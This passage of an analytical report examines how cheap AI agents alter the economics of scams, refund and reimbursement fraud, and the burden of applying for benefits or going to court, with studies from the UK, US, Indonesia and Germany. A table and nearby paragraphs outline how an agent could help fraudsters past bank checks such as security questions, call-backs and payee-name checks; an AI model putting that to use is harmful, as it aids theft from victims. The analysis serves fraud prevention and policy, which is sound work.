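| Result if each conversation costs $1 | $39,000 profit | $19,950 profit |

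At $100 a conversation, the polished message loses money because 980 of the 1,000 people who reply never pay. With an agent that can hold a conversation for $1, it earns about twice as much as the crude one, and the number of victims doubles. The polished message earns more than the crude one whenever a conversation costs less than about $21. Even if the agent, at $1 a conversation, persuaded only half as many people as a human would, the polished message would still earn $19,000, more than the human made from the crude one.

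The cost of labour also protected people who would fall only for an unusual scam. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of users are viable targets, a success is worth nine times the cost of an attempt, and the scammer can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time. A scammer maximising profit pursues 34% of the viable targets. If 20 scams each work on a twentieth of those people, scammers pursue only 2% of them, because each scammer has to search the same crowd for far fewer victims. Cutting the cost of an attempt by 99%, with everything else unchanged, raises the share pursued to about 98% with one scam and 68% with 20.

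Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on success rates. The Nigerian story might come mostly from novices who copy an easy, familiar format and rarely earn anything. If so, Herley is wrong about why the emails are crude, but anyone who answers every reply by hand still spends time on each one, as his model assumes.

An agent doesn't eliminate all the effort and expense of a scam. To empty a victim's bank account, a scammer usually has to recruit and manage mules, people whose own accounts receive the stolen money. An agent can write to potential mules, but it can't produce bank accounts the way it does conversations.

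### How much of the growth in fraud comes from AI?

AI can write the opening message as well as an expert can. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four sets of phishing emails by the share of recipients who clicked the link. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, and also 54% for emails from an AI tool that researched each recipient and wrote the message by itself. When a person could step in to improve the AI's work, the rate was 56%, so an attacker would lose very little by leaving the person out. But the study didn't measure whether recipients would go on to pay, and it didn't cover the long conversation that takes up the scammer's time in Herley's model.

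Criminals seem to have been slow to use this ability. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that AI wrote using the target's social media posts with real phishing emails from an industry collection. Automated judges found personalisation in 75% to 92% of the AI emails but in only 8.6% of the real ones. Some of the real emails may also have been written with AI.

The Columbia finding that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025 is consistent with this. The researchers calibrated their detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release, which were almost certainly written by people. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes the study as the first to measure AI's role in such attacks. AI's share was much lower, about 14%, for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.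 These messages need more research and more careful follow-up than spam. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that the attackers mostly used AI to polish their English and produce variants of the same message, and that they compared the variants to see which worked best. The security company Barracuda had caught all the emails in the study, so the shares could differ among those that got through.

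Text-message scams that depend on a reply, such as a romantic approach or a supposed wrong number, take the most labour. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which draws on scams that people posted to Reddit, found a sharp rise in these between 2022 and 2023, around when ChatGPT became widely available. The timing hints that AI may have reduced that labour, but the researchers couldn't tell which messages AI had written, and other work shows that people still do much of the work.

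The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $20.877 billion in losses for 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about 4% of the total. Even if none of those losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the year's increase. The true share could be higher, because victims who never suspected AI can't report it. It could also be lower, because the IC3 label means only that the criminal used AI, and the crime might have succeeded without it.

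British figures separate authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into making a transfer, from unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 2%, to £343.5 million. We would expect this pattern if persuading victims now took less effort. But criminals might also have turned to persuasion because card security had improved, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

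The UK's National Fraud Database recorded over 220,000 cases in the same period, a record for the first half of a year. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the surge to account takeover and identity fraud, which often require the fraudster to answer a bank's or shop's questions in someone else's name. These figures don't measure AI's contribution either.

### Refunds and other claims on businesses

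A business that receives a small claim has Herley's problem in reverse, because it must decide how much work to put into checking the claim. Suppose a shop refunds a $20 mug when a customer sends a photograph of the pieces, and investigating a claim properly would take $15 of staff time. If 5% of claims are false, investigating 100 of them costs $1,500 and saves $100. On these invented numbers, the shop should keep paying without investigating until three quarters of its claims are false, unless investigations also deter later fraud. A shop can therefore tolerate a lot of fraud before it has a financial reason to end a generous policy, but if it does end the policy, honest customers lose it too.

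When a customer claimed a mug was broken, asking for a photograph helped the shop because a dishonest customer needed a broken mug or some skill with editing software. An image generator can make the picture in seconds, and an agent can write the apologetic covering note and answer the shop's follow-up questions.

In a chargeback, another entry on Narayanan's list, a customer asks the card issuer to reverse a payment, and the shop must send evidence to contest it. The customer needs a real card and a real purchase, so each card issuer can see how often the same person complains. An insurance claimant needs a policy, and the insurer can look up earlier claims and raise the premium. Sign-up offers are easier to abuse repeatedly because they require only a new account, and in many countries phone verification for one costs pennies. But a single false insurance claim may be worth thousands of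 pounds, so a fraudster doesn't need to repeat it often.

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of domestic authorised push payment (APP) fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. This gives customers a reason to invent scams. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, firms rejected only 0.2% of claims, worth 0.5% of the total value, because they believed the customer had made them up. A few firms suspected that invented claims were rising but said they lacked the evidence to reject them.

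The rejected claims don't include false claims that succeeded, and in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew the scheme existed. Still, the rules give a reason to expect little abuse by agents, because they create obstacles that an agent can't remove by writing a perfect description of the scam. The customer claims under a real name, may have to agree to a police report, and can lose up to £100 of the refund as an excess. A false claim also needs a real transfer to an accomplice, whose bank must cover half the refund and so has reason to examine the account.

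### Delays, call-backs and name checks

Banks use several other safeguards before they release money. Some mainly take effort to get past, while others require something a fraudster can't supply just by working longer.

| Measure | What gets a fraudster past it | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Security questions | Facts about the customer | It can gather many of them from public posts and leaked data |
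| Long phone queue | Patience | It can wait in many queues at once |
| Document upload | A convincing image | It can produce one quickly, unless the bank checks with the issuer |
| Payment delay | A victim who stays deceived until the money moves | It can keep reassuring the victim |
| Call-back on a known number | Control of that phone, or a customer who will lie | It can coach the customer |
| Payee-name check | An account in a matching name, or a victim who ignores the warning | It can invent an excuse for the mismatch |
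| Transfer limit | More accounts, or more time before anyone notices | It can work on more victims at once |

A call-back is useful even against a flawless message. Suppose an email tells a company that a supplier has changed its bank details, and a clerk rings the number on last year's contract. An agent can imitate the supplier's style and answer the phone number in the email's signature, but it can't answer the supplier's real phone. The consumer organisation Which? similarly advises people to check any claim through contact details they already trust. A call-back can still fail if a customer believes the scammer and tells the bank that everything is fine.

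Delays have the same weak point. British banks must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, but since 30 October 2024 they have been able to hold a suspicious one for up to 72 hours longer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions. By the end of that next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need the time to make enquiries of the customer or another relevant party, and it may hold the payment no longer than necessary. The financial regulator, the FCA, says banks don't have to use the power.

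A scammer's AI agent could message the victim throughout the extra three days, so the wait would not tire the scammer. The delay helps if a bank employee, a relative or the police can reach the victim in that time and be believed. Firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell". The delay therefore relies on the victim trusting whoever intervenes, rather than on the scammer losing patience, and it still takes up staff time.

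Payee-name checks (Confirmation of Payee in the UK) compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. A scammer posing as a tax office then has to explain to the victim why the account belongs to a private individual. Checks like this are quick for honest customers, whereas a queue makes them wait as long as the fraudster.

### What changed when banks had to pay

The reimbursement rule changes who loses the money without making fraud more work for the fraudster. The customer's bank and the bank that received the stolen money each pay half, so the receiving bank now has a direct reason to look for mule accounts.

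Frontier Economics estimates that APP losses through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, after allowing for a regular summer peak. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so the drop didn't come from people making fewer payments. Customers also recovered 65% of what they lost, up from 54%. Fraud prevention, claims handling and compliance cost the industry an extra £44 million to £56 million a year.

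The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. But the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the largest cut among the five that had received the least was 23%. Firms with unusually high rates would probably have improved somewhat anyway, because extreme figures tend to move back toward the average, but the interviews suggest that the rule also had an effect. One firm said that its potential bill had led the chief executive to review its controls. It then began to hold risky payments and added clearer warnings and new machine-learning models. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

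These results don't measure the delay power separately. Frontier Economics did not evaluate that law or payee-name checks. Some firms introduced payment holds in response to the reimbursement rule, but they made many other changes at the same time.

Some fraud also moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. This rise is smaller than the £73 million fall. Estimated losses through payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from £59 million to £153 million, but that increase began before the rule and most of it may already be in the main estimate.

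UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation. However, UK Finance counts a case when a bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment. Investment scams take up to 18 months on average to come to light, so many claims from 2025 concern payments made before the rule. This delay explains less of the 22% rise in early 2026, because an investment scam that surfaced in the first half of 2026 after 18 months would have happened in the second half of 2024, around when the rule began. The rise may therefore include a real increase in recent scams, which the evaluation couldn't have captured because its data ended in September 2025.

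### Defenders have agents too

Defenders can also use AI agents to waste a scammer's time. In 2012, Herley suggested filling the scammer's inbox with replies from plausible people who will never pay. In the earlier example, 1,000 fake replies to the crude message would turn the human scammer's $15,000 profit into an $85,000 loss. *Send to which account?* (2025) tested a language model that plays the victim, and it kept scammers talking for an average of 12.2 turns over 10.9 days.

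This defence relies on the scammer's labour as much as the crude email did. If an agent held the conversations for $1 each, the same 1,000 fake replies would cut the profit on the polished message only from $39,000 to $38,000. Fake victims would be more useful if they could get the scammer to name a mule account, which a bank could then freeze. The scammer would have to replace that account, however little the conversation cost.

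Banks also use AI to spot suspicious payments. UK Finance says the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025. In the first half of that year, banks stopped 70p of every pound that criminals tried to take through such fraud. These are the banks' own figures, and they combine AI with every other control. They don't show how many legitimate payments the banks blocked.

Such a figure could be misleading when fraud is easy to retry. Suppose a thief tries to take £1,000 from an account, fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth. A bank that counts each attempt separately would report £9,000 prevented and £1,000 lost, a 90% success rate, although the thief got the full £1,000. If agents make more attempts, the amount prevented could rise without any improvement in protection.

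Losses are harder to inflate in this way. Unauthorised losses fell 2% in early 2026 and recorded cases fell 17%, which is some evidence that banks' defences are keeping up where they can recognise a payment the customer didn't make. In APP fraud the real customer makes the payment, often from their usual phone, so the bank has to judge whether somebody has deceived them. To test how much an AI model helps with that judgement, a bank could apply it to a random half of its payments and publish the losses and false alarms for both halves.

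## Did paperwork ever keep out the right people?

Every measure that slows fraudsters also burdens honest people, and honest people applying for government benefits may give up altogether. When AI makes a benefits form easy to fill in, we lose a useful filter if the form mainly kept out people who didn't need the money, but the change is an improvement if it mainly kept out the poorest.

In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divide the burdens citizens face in dealing with the state into three types. Learning costs are the work of finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies. In one survey they cite, 43% of people eligible for a large American tax credit for low earners didn't know about it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and interviews. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's affairs.

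AI agents could reduce all three, according to Schmitz and colleagues. An agent can find benefits, fill in forms, and deal with the rejections and follow-up calls that people find dehumanising. It probably does less to ease the shame some people feel about taking the money.

Administrative burdens often have a legitimate purpose. A means-tested programme needs more paperwork than a pension that nearly everyone gets, because it has to tell eligible people from ineligible ones. But politicians can also use these burdens to change policy quietly. Moynihan and colleagues studied Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, under three governors of Wisconsin, and found that the paperwork grew or shrank with each governor's politics.

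### How a pointless form can help

The economic case for burdens comes from *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982). A government wants to help the people who need money most, but it can't observe need directly. Suppose a payment would raise one eligible person's wellbeing by 100 units and another's by only 10. If applying lowers each person's wellbeing by 11 units, only the needier person applies, so the government learns who needs the money more without investigating anyone.

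The needier person also has to go through the ordeal that does this sorting. Finkelstein's lecture slides, *Redistribution* (2025), give the algebra for deciding whether the sorting justifies that burden. In an invented example, Asha and Ben both qualify for a payment of £100. Asha is skipping meals, so the money is worth 300 points of wellbeing to her. Ben has savings, so it is worth 40 points to him. Each £100 payment reduces taxpayers' wellbeing by 100 points.

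With no form, Asha and Ben both claim. They gain 340 points and taxpayers lose 200, for a net gain of 140. If claiming requires a form that takes each of them 41 points of effort, Ben would lose a point by applying, so he doesn't. Asha still gains 259 points after subtracting her effort, taxpayers lose 100, and the net gain rises to 159. The form wasted 41 points of Asha's effort, but it saved taxpayers £100 that would have done Ben only 40 points of good.

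Sorting people correctly isn't enough to justify the form. If the money were worth 60 points to Ben, the form would have to take 61 points of effort to deter him, and the net gain would be 139 points with the form and 160 without it.

The example also assumes that Asha and Ben find the form equally hard. Nichols and Zeckhauser were relying on ordeals that burden the less needy more, such as a long queue, which costs a high earner more in lost wages. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that the same model can give the opposite result if the burden is mental work rather than time. If the form is a 10-point burden for Ben, who does paperwork for a living, and a 320-point burden for Asha, who reads poorly and has lost her documents, only Ben applies.

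| | Who applies | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| No form | Both | 140 |
| The form costs each of them 41 | Asha | 159 |
| The form costs Ben 10 and Asha 320 | Ben | −70 |
| An agent cuts the cost to 1 for each | Both | 138 |

In the third case, society would be better off with no payment at all. With the original values, a form that deters Ben is better than no form only if Asha finds it less than one and a half times as hard as he does. An agent that fills in the form for both of them does a little harm where the form was sorting them well and a lot of good where it was sorting them badly.

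Finkelstein contrasts this arithmetic with the view that a benefit is an entitlement, so everyone who qualifies should get it. On that view, Ben is owed his £100 however little he needs it, and a form that discourages him has failed. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, emphasise that burdens can defeat a programme's purpose by keeping eligible people out.

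### Who stays away in practice

The best evidence for a useful ordeal comes from Indonesia, where Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (*Self-Targeting*, 2016) found that a small burden on applicants directed money to poorer people. The programme paid an average of $130 a year for six years and was meant for roughly the poorest 5% of households. The researchers randomly assigned 400 villages to two procedures. In half the villages, officials listed households that might be poor, visited them at home and enrolled those that passed a test based on their possessions. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the same test, at an average cost of about $1.70 per household in time and travel.

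Poorer households were much more likely to apply. Among households poorer than 95% of the population, 61% applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% near the top. Of the poorest twentieth, 16% received the benefit where people had to apply and 7% where officials came to them. In the richer half, who shouldn't have received anything, the shares were 1% and 2.5%. Recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than recipients elsewhere. When the researchers compared villages within the same area, the gap shrank to 11% and was no longer statistically significant. In a larger sample collected later, it was 18% to 19%.

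The trip to register did little to sort rich from poor. When Alatas and colleagues moved the registration site further away in some villages, fewer people applied, but rich and poor dropped out alike. Their explanation for the sorting is that better-off households expected to fail the test and so didn't bother to apply. Facilitators had also held meetings in each hamlet to explain that the programme was for the very poor.

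A household in the middle of the range had only a 3.6% chance of qualifying. Even that chance was worth about $28 over six years, far more than the cost of the trip, yet most such households didn't go. They may have cared little about payments years away, or disliked the trip more than their wages would suggest. An agent that applied online for everyone would remove this reluctance, and the asset test would then have to reject all the people who used to rule themselves out. Even the better procedure missed 84% of the poorest households.

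Making it harder to apply for American disability benefits disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified. Deshpande and Li studied the closure of 118 Social Security field offices, where staff help people apply but don't make the medical decisions. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs at least two years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, so the approval rate dropped by about 7% (0.84/0.90 ≈ 0.93). It would have risen if the closures had mostly deterred people with no chance of approval.

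Applications fell by 34% among people with moderately severe conditions, but by only 5% among the least severe cases and 3% among the most severe. They fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to the longer drive and 54% to crowding at the remaining offices. Approvals may also have dropped partly because people who lost the staff's help described their conditions less fully.

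Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, reduced a burden instead of raising it. They studied about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, but weren't receiving it. A third got a letter saying they probably qualified, a third got the letter and an offer of help with the application by phone, and the rest got nothing. Nine months later, 6% of those who got nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who were also offered help.

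The additional enrollees were less needy. SNAP pays more to people with less income, and the average monthly benefit was $146 in the group that got neither a letter nor help, $115 with the letter and $101 with help. If the people who would have enrolled anyway still did, the additional enrollees in the letter and help groups were getting only about $80 a month. They had also been less ill. So the old burden had been deterring people who needed the benefit less, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict.

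### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the burdens were different. The Indonesian households had to make a short trip and answer questions in person, which is tedious but takes little skill. The American closures left applicants without someone who knew how to complete the forms. Language models most directly reduce this second kind of burden, so the disability result is more relevant to AI.

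The studies also used different measures. Alatas and colleagues measured how poor the recipients were, Deshpande and Li mainly looked at whether applicants met the government's standard, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo looked at how much benefit people received and how ill they were. By Deshpande and Li's measure, the help in Pennsylvania did no harm, because officials rejected about 22% of applications in all three groups. Deshpande and Li's conclusion about office closures also depends on who is supposed to benefit. By the government's current standard, the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, but if only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, closing the offices was worthwhile.

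Each study also describes only the people whose behaviour it changed. About 70% of the Pennsylvanians who got a letter never phoned, and they looked needier than those who did. The experiment therefore shows who responds to a modest amount of help. The people facing the greatest difficulties may need much more.

A reform in Virginia supports this reading. Until 2012, Virginians had to post or hand-deliver long forms to their local office to claim SNAP, Medicaid or cash welfare. The state then put all three on one website. Cholli and Wu (2026), in *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net*, estimate that this raised the number of people receiving more than one benefit by an average of 57,000, or 4.1%, over the next three years. Between 38% and 62% of the increase came from people who would otherwise have received only one. These people had weaker work histories and more contact with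 the criminal justice system than either people new to the benefits or people who would have claimed several anyway. The old forms had kept some very disadvantaged people from getting a second benefit, even though the state already knew of them through the first.

The website opened across the whole state at once, so Cholli and Wu had no region without it to use as a comparison. They instead combined the jump near offices when the site opened with the change in places far from an office relative to places nearby. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that paperwork reliably keeps out those who need help least.

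### When everyone entitled to claim does so

Better access can push spending over budget even when every claim is valid. Suppose a million people are each entitled to £1,000 a year, and 60% of them claim. A department that plans from past take-up, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does, will set aside £600 million. If AI agents then help everyone else claim, spending will rise to £1 billion.

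The true increase may be smaller, because people put off by the form are often entitled to less. If newcomers received only 55% of the old average payment, roughly as in Pennsylvania, the bill would be £820 million, still 37% over budget. The risk depends on how many people currently miss out. A programme that already reaches 95% of those entitled can gain few more, but older American estimates collected by Moynihan and colleagues put take-up of unemployment insurance at only 30% to 60%.

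Take-up has risen a lot before. Finkelstein's slides show SNAP reaching 65% of eligible households in 1996 and 84% in 2019, after governments deliberately made it easier to get. Governments had more than two decades to find the money, and they might have less time if agents raise take-up. Where a budget can't grow, Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to cut entitlements, which usually takes legislation. If the original £600 million were spread over a million people, each would get £600 a year, and those who had managed the form all along would lose £400 a year.

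Small claims also cost money to handle. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite an estimate that running SNAP costs about $178 a year per recipient. The minimum benefit at the time was $192 a year, so the government spent nearly as much administering such a claim as it paid out.

### Telling good claims from bad ones

When an application gets easier, some of the new claims come from entitled people who had been missing out, some from people with a weak case who think it is now worth a try, and some from fraudsters. Neither the total number of claims nor the approval rate shows how many came from each group. If an office used to approve 750 of 1,000 claims and now approves 1,500 of 2,000, its approval rate is still 75%. The additional 750 people it pays could all be entitled, or they could all be fraudsters the staff missed.

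Random audits are the most direct way to find out. If staff investigate a few hundred approved claims by checking with employers or visiting people at home, they can estimate what share should have been rejected. To know whether that share has changed, they need to have run the same audit before the surge.

If an office records why it rejects applications, it can find the weak claims among the rejections. In Pennsylvania, phone help seems to have raised the share of rejections where the applicant withdrew or missed an appointment, and lowered the share where officials found the applicant ineligible. That looks more like half-hearted interest than cheating. Appeals are a useful check, because if more of them succeed after a surge in applications, overworked staff may be rejecting good claims.

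To learn whether the newly served people are the neediest, an agency has to link claims to earnings or health records and estimate who still isn't claiming. Surveys are a poor substitute, since Cholli and Wu found that conventional ones in Virginia missed 30% to 60% of the people receiving both SNAP and Medicaid.

None of these records shows that AI caused the change. To test whether it did, an agency could repeat the Pennsylvania experiment with an AI agent in place of the phone adviser, offering it to a random half of the people who seem to qualify but haven't claimed. The agency would also need to follow the people who ignore the offer, since in Pennsylvania they were the needier ones. The trial would reveal little about organised fraud, because fraudsters apply without being invited, so the audits would have to continue too.

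## What happened to public services when applying and complaining became easy?

Most evidence on how AI has changed demand for public services comes from counts of applications, complaints and lawsuits, and from officials' opinions about how people wrote them. Schmitz and colleagues gathered 84 such cases from 11 jurisdictions in a dataset they released in August 2026.

They define flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. Suppose a council used to get 100 one-page complaints a month. If it now gets 200, that is flooding by number. If it still gets 100, but each is now eight pages long and cites a dozen laws, that is flooding by complexity.

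### From 2,288 candidates to 84 cases

The search covered 12 countries, from Estonia to Brazil, and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and freedom of information. For each combination, a language model with web access suggested services that AI might be straining, which produced 2,288 candidates. Other model calls looked for evidence on each one and reviewed it sceptically, and a human reviewer made the final decision. To enter the dataset, a case had to meet three criteria:

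1. There is a plausible and specific way for AI to make the service easier to use, such as by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Demand has changed in a way that this mechanism could produce. A rising count is not enough without an official statement or another good source.
3. A government source or a reputable outside one, such as an established newspaper, attributes the change to AI.

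The third criterion excluded the most candidates. The 84 remaining cases are about 4% of the original list, but that share is not a reliable estimate of the proportion of public services that AI is flooding. Using the model to look for likely cases would make it too high, and excluding services whose staff never mentioned AI in public would make it too low.

| Feature | Share of the 84 cases |
|---|---|
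| Government officials say AI is involved | 69% |
| More requests | 60% |
| More complex requests | 90% |
| Both | 50% |
| Mainly text that a language model wrote | 87% |

In 34 of the cases, requests became more complex without becoming more numerous. An agency that watches only its monthly totals would miss these.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of the surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT's release. The dataset also over-represents services where staff noticed something odd about the letters. They argue that any explanation other than AI would have to account for independent mistakes across many countries, services and news outlets, but those mistakes might not be independent. Officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and those with a growing backlog may find it easier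 to blame chatbots than their own decisions.

Officials often have direct evidence that AI wrote a letter, such as a citation to a court ruling that doesn't exist, but they can't tell from this whether the sender would have written without AI. A man who would have sent one angry page in 2020 and now sends ten pages makes the office's work more complex without increasing the number of complaints.

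### People with chatbots, so far

In almost every case, a person used a chatbot to write the text and did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of more advanced use, such as agents navigating government websites on their own. The simpler use could still be very common. Google researchers classified about 1% of requests to the company's Gemini model as help with government, which Freedman estimates is around two billion requests a year, though many of those are presumably questions that never lead to a submission.

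The dataset would probably miss some autonomous agents, though. A 60-page complaint full of invented law is easy to recognise, but an agent that ticks boxes on an online form gives the same answers a person would. Officials would see only more forms coming in, and could put that down to the economy or a rule change.

### Germany's social courts

German social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Benefit claimants pay no court fees, so the main obstacle to suing was the work of preparing a case. Germany has only 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag.

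Schmitz and colleagues cite a legal news report that some of these courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Official figures for two parts of the country show smaller increases. The seven courts in the state of Hesse received 20,330 new cases in 2025, up 19% from 17,067 (Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026)). The court in Duisburg, which serves about 2.3 million people, received 10,850, up 13% (Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026)). The 55% figure may cover only urgent cases, which rose by 53% in Duisburg, or only a few badly affected courts.

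In an urgent application, the claimant asks for a provisional ruling because waiting would do serious harm, such as the loss of a home. Urgent applications have increased much faster than ordinary lawsuits. The last row of the table uses figures from three advocacy groups, as reported in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026).

| Cases | Ordinary lawsuits | Urgent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Duisburg, all subjects, 2025 | +10% | +53% |
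| Duisburg, basic income support, 2025 | +1% | +45% |
| All of Germany, against job centres, January to July 2026 | +19% | +125% |

Local reports show similar increases. Urgent cases rose by almost 60% in Baden-Württemberg, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026), and more than doubled at a court in the north, according to ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026).

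The rules of the urgent procedure may explain why chatbot users would choose it. In Duisburg, an urgent case takes 1.65 months on average, compared with 13.65 months for an ordinary lawsuit. The claimant in an urgent case only has to persuade the judge that the claim is more likely than not to be valid, whereas an ordinary lawsuit requires near certainty. The claimant must also show that the matter can't wait, which takes more legal writing, but if a chatbot does that writing, there is little reason not to use the urgent procedure.

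### Hardship, harsher decisions or AI?

The president of Hesse's higher social court instead attributes the rise in cases to a weak economy and rising living costs, which lead more people to claim benefits and more of them to end up in a dispute. He expects welfare reforms to bring further cases. The new rules for basic income support took effect on 1 July 2026, so they can't directly explain the rise in 2025 or during most of the period in the table's last row. Sanktionsfrei, one of the advocacy groups behind the national figures, says job centres have started to make much harsher decisions.

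Ordinary lawsuits provide a rough test of these explanations. If poverty or harsh decisions were the main cause, we would expect both ordinary lawsuits and urgent applications about basic income support to increase. In Duisburg, ordinary lawsuits rose only from 2,530 to 2,555, while urgent applications rose from 503 to 728. That favours AI as an explanation, though not decisively, because people whose rent money is stopped by a job centre have good reason to go straight to the urgent procedure.

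Local policy also contributed. Duisburg's court attributes many urgent cases about assistants for disabled children in nurseries to a change in how a regional authority approves those assistants. The change affected social assistance, where urgent applications doubled over the year, but it wouldn't explain the rise in disputes about basic income support.

Comparing types of case also leaves the question open. In Hesse, new cases about basic income support rose by 42% in 2025 and pension cases by 9%, while accident insurance cases stayed level. Judges in Gelsenkirchen believe that AI helps write a considerable share of submissions in basic income cases, especially for people without lawyers, and that it matters less in pension cases (Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026)). But rising prices and harsh decisions also hurt people on basic income support the most, so either explanation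 fits this pattern.

The surge in Duisburg began in the second half of 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The delay is only weak evidence against AI as the cause, since people may take time to learn that a chatbot can write to a court and then quickly start using it that way, as Mowshowitz expects when a barrier drops. AI probably explains a good part of the rise in urgent applications, but its share of the smaller rise in ordinary lawsuits is much harder to estimate.

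The total number of cases is not unusual by past standards. Hesse's courts received 23,289 in 2016, more than in 2025. New cases across Germany fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), a social welfare association. Officials in Hesse had even been discussing job cuts. VdK thinks people had lost trust in the courts because the courts were run-down and inefficient. Some of the new claimants may therefore be people whom the courts had previously deterred.

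So far the courts have mostly coped. Hesse's judges closed 8% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and their backlog grew by only 2%. Urgent cases took 1.2 months on average, down from 1.5, while ordinary lawsuits took 20.7 months, up from 20. But 6,138 new cases arrived in the first quarter of 2026, 46% more than a year earlier. If cases kept arriving at that rate and judges closed as many as in 2025, the backlog would grow by about 4,700 cases a year, or 18%. In August 2026 the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases filed with AI's help could block the justice system (Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

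The federal government was more cautious when members of parliament asked about other kinds of court. It said it knew people used AI to write submissions but had no concrete findings of a recent increase.

### Tribunals, complaints and medical certificates

Freedman reports that Britain's employment tribunals received 39% more claims in the year to March 2026, and that some hearings now have dates in 2029. AI may have contributed, since workers stand to gain a lot from a successful claim but used to need a lawyer or a good grasp of procedure to bring one. A weak job market or new employment rights would also bring more claims, and Freedman accepts that AI may not be the only reason for the surges he describes. Long waits could also affect who settles. An employer with a weak case can offer little to someone who would otherwise wait three years, and even an employer with a strong case may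 pay to end the dispute.

In American federal courts, people without lawyers bring a growing share of cases, and their cases are getting longer. Shah and Levy found a "dramatic increase" in both since 2022 (*Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, 2026), and Schmitz and colleagues presume AI is driving it. An economic downturn that produced more lawsuits of every kind wouldn't by itself raise the share brought without lawyers. Higher legal fees could, and they might also make these cases longer on average, because people who would once have hired a lawyer may have more complicated disputes. Court filings are public, so researchers can look for signs of AI in the text, which they usually can't do with letters to a benefits office.

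*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes complaints about banks and lenders, had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI rather than to bad actors. Chen's account of the bureau's figures is second-hand, and the attribution needs stronger support because companies that file template complaints for many customers could also cause a steep rise. To tell these explanations apart, the bureau would need to know how many different people complained and how many of the texts were nearly identical.

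Brazil is one of the few cases in the dataset where people mainly used AI to lie. Some applicants for its temporary disability benefit submitted medical certificates made with AI. Schmitz and colleagues class this as flooding by complexity alone, since the difficulty lies in checking each document rather than in the number of claims. As with the photographs of broken mugs, a forgery helps only if staff accept it without further checks, such as a doctor's examination or a call to the clinic. People forged certificates before AI, so a rise in detected fakes could also mean that the agency had started looking harder.

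### What the staff have to read

British public bodies say complaints have grown in number and length, and caseworkers have had to handle the extra work without a bigger budget, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (November 2026). The article calls the result an "AI clog". Chatbots invent sources or cite irrelevant ones, and many complainants believe the chatbot has given them a case that can't be refuted.

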